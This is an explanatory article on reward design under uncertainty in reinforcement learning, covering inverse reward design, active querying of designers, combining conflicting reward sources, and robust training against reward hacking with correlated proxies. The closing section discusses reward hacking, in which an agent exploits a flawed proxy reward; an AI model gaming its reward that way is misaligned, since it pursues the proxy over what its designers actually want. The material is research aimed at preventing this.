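These results are encouraging, but the test was small and a program took the designer's place. Inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in anything larger than a gridworld. The rewards are weighted sums of features, so the method can't succeed if no such sum comes close to the true reward. That would probably happen if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell. The model also assumes that designers make random errors, but nearly all the Hungry Thirsty experts made the same one.

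A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would go around the unknown terrain even if that terrain were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually want one reward that works everywhere, and often find that a change which fixes the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment and leave it to an algorithm to reconcile them. The posterior multiplies the evidence from $N$ environments:

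$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i)$$

Suppose each cell of dirt has a weight of −1 and Alice has two yards. In the first, she wants the robot to cross eight cells of dirt instead of four of grass, so she gives grass a weight of −10. In the second, the detour is 20 cells of dirt, so she wants the robot to cross the four cells of grass, and she gives grass a weight of −1.5. Neither weight works in the other yard. But her choice of route in the first yard implies only that the penalty for a cell of grass is more than 2, and her choice in the second implies only that it is less than 5, so any weight between −2 and −5 gives the right behaviour in both.

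Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty designed rewards for five gridworlds, and 60 set four reward weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a vase, a table, and a person's head and body. Each participant tried designing one reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each. On average over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it much easier.

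Some of the reduction in regret might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than the separate rewards, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This lowered the regret from single rewards in the gridworlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In further gridworld studies, the benefits were smaller, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-off was easy to find either way, and with all five, the designer had to consider all of them at once in every environment. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

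Participants also saw the path they had to produce. In real work, a designer first has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and may not decide consistently across environments.

### Asking the designer

A learner can infer from a finished reward what the designer considers best in training, but little about how she would rank the other options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights on stops and price until the program picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7, and considers the job done. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgot to give those flights a weight, and on the next search it buys one.

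IRD alone can't fix this, because the $7 flight was the best one in training whether or not she minds flying at night. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she picks the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2.

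Asking a designer to compare rewards two at a time can reveal much more about her preferences than asking her once to pick the best of a large set. With ten rewards, a single pick has only ten possible answers, while pairwise comparisons can eventually reveal a perfectly consistent designer's complete ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

To find a useful question, the algorithm maximises

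$$H(\text{answer}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r^*)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is large when even someone who knew the true reward couldn't predict it, because the options are too close for Alice to choose reliably. The best questions are therefore hard for the algorithm and easy for Alice. In another type of question, the algorithm fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the remaining few, for instance with sliders, while she watches how the behaviour changes.

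Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a gridworld with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD. Actively chosen questions helped considerably more and often identified the true reward completely. Large questions did better than small ones only at the very beginning.

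In one test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the designer saw only weighted sums of features. The algorithm could still infer the true reward if it allowed for interactions. If it wrongly assumed a weighted sum, it became nearly certain of its answer but had high regret.

All the answers came from a program that made random errors at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed, so real designers would probably do worse. These questions also can't determine the weight on lava, because Alice judges the options by what the robot would do in the training yard, which has no lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively choosing the training environments too.

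### When a written and a recovered reward disagree

A designer may have both a written reward and one recovered from demonstrations for the same task. If the model behind each is correct, using both can only help. Skalse and colleagues note in their work on ambiguity that different sources can provide complementary information, and a reward that fits one may not fit the other.

When one of the models is wrong, combining the two sources can produce a confident wrong answer, as with the commuter who wrongly believed that road B was closed. A written reward based on travel time makes B better than A by 1, while the reward recovered from the commuter's trips makes it worse by 3.5. Suppose a designer takes each number as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and multiplies the two curves, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence. The result is a bell curve centred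 on −1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which puts the true value of 1 more than six standard deviations away. The combined curve is narrower than either original, even though neither source supported a value near −1.25.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when sources conflict in this way, at least one method must be confidently wrong, and the learner should fall back on a broader distribution that takes both possibilities seriously. The learner can then put off decisions that it can't reverse, and ask about the reward in the meantime. They list four requirements for such a distribution:

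1. It should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source has got a different weight wrong.
2. It should include trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should appear about equally often.

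They illustrate the second requirement with an assistant that books flights. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest that she prefers cheap ones, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Four flights are available, and the table shows their scores for these two rewards and for two in between:

| Flight | (−1, −9) | (−9, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) |
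|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −10 | −19 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−7** | −12 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −8 | **−10** |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −10 | −11 |

The assistant would pick the $9 flight based on Alice's statement and the $1 flight based on her bookings. It would pick the $2 flight using the weights (−1, −1), which combine the dollar weight from her statement with the hour weight from her bookings. If an hour is worth $2 to her, the $6 flight is best. Every flight is the right choice under some plausible reward, so the assistant should ask her before it buys anything.

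### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws one reward for the distribution like this:

1. Pick a random number $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run comes from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability $b$, and otherwise from one that optimises the second.
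3. Treat the whole set as demonstrations by one person, and find a reward for them with maximum causal entropy IRL.

Repeating this many times gives the distribution. As in IRD, the algorithm turns the given rewards into demonstrations and then learns from those.

IRL matches the average features of its demonstrations, so every reward in the distribution leads to behavior whose average features lie between those of the two original rewards. If the robot would use the same amount of soap under both original rewards, it would also use that amount under every reward that MIRD draws. An agent using any of these rewards therefore earns at least as much true return as it would with the worse of the two originals. Both guarantees apply only in the environment of the simulated runs, and only to an agent that plans with the same amount of randomness as the IRL model assumes.

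The flight example shows how a reward that fits the simulated runs can fail elsewhere. Suppose half the runs book the $9 flight and half the $1 flight. IRL must then find a reward that makes these two equally good and the two middle flights worse. Dollars and hours add up to 10 for each of the booked flights, but only to 7 and 8 for the other two. The only weights that fit are therefore equal and positive, which means Alice likes to pay more and travel longer. This reward reproduces the mix of bookings, but it would be absurd for any other list of flights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD does not meet the second requirement when the sources conflict on more than one weight.

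A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") also simulates agents with mixed weights such as (−1, −1), so the $2 flight appears among the demonstrations. This is how four of the methods they analysed compare:

| Method | Includes mixed weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | If they agree on all of it | No |
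| Multiply two bell curves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Even if they agree on only part of it | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all the mixed weights agree too | Yes |

They tested seven methods in a small kitchen gridworld. The agent can turn flour into dough and then bake the dough into a cake or avocado toast, or it can make pasta directly from the flour. None of these steps is reversible. The agent chose the action $a$ with the highest value of

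$$Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\; 0\big)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The second term is a penalty for losing the ability to do well under other rewards in the distribution.

In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both gave pasta a small positive weight. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, because both sources might be wrong and Alice might want pasta. Which choice is better depends on how the sources are wrong. A method that relies more on what the sources agree on gives less protection against errors they share.

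In another test, both sources favoured cake. The agent baked one with every method except the bell curves, which were so wide that they put the probability of Alice disliking cake at about 22%. When one source favoured toast much more strongly than the other favoured cake, adding the rewards always led to toast. The agent was most likely to wait at the dough stage with MIRD and MIRD-IF, though it sometimes did nothing.

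The researchers wrote most of the input rewards by hand. They inferred one from the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake, but none from demonstrations, so they did not test combining a written reward with one recovered from demonstrations. Each draw also needs a complete run of IRL, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn could take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

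### One formula for every source

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all these kinds of evidence in the same way. A person chooses an option $c$ from a set, and each option stands for some robot behaviour $\psi(c)$. The better that behaviour is under the true reward $r$, the more likely the person is to choose the option:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

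To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to say what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option stands for:

| What the person does | What they could have done | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two runs | Preferred the other | The chosen run |
| Demonstrates a run | Demonstrated any other run | The demonstrated run |
| Writes a reward | Written any other reward | What the robot does with it in training |
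| Switches the robot off | Left it on | The run so far, then standing still |

The first row is the Bradley–Terry model, the second is maximum entropy IRL in its simplest form, and the third is IRD. A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead, so they presumably thought a correction wouldn't be enough.

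Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each source. The same multiplication went wrong for the commuter. A lower $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, because $\beta$ describes how random a person's errors are, and the commuter's error wasn't random. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

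### Beyond gridworlds

Recent work also plans under an uncertain reward but aims to use less computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes an approximate distribution over rewards from demonstrations, then trains a policy that does well either on average or by a risk-averse measure. One such measure is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, which is less extreme than planning for the single worst reward. The method can also choose where the next demonstration should start to reduce the uncertainty or improve the policy as much as possible.

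Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do without a posterior. They consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the prior reward under a reference policy, and train the agent for the worst of them. This builds on the definition of a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues. The agent never has to search through these rewards, because a formula gives the worst case directly. If a policy raises the prior reward by $g$ standard deviations over the reference policy, the true reward changes by at least

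$$r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ again measures how differently the two policies divide their time. With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 0.4 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.25, this guarantees an improvement of 0.14, compared with 0.125 from the earlier bound.

Liu and colleagues trained neural-network policies in five environments modelled on real problems. They report that their method gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and steadier results when the correlation varied. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method also shows which weights the policy would do worst under, so a designer can check whether those weights are plausible.

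The correlation doesn't limit how bad the reward can be in states the reference policy never visits, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those states. If the reference policy has driven only on dirt and grass, the robot has to avoid both lava and gold until someone provides evidence about them.
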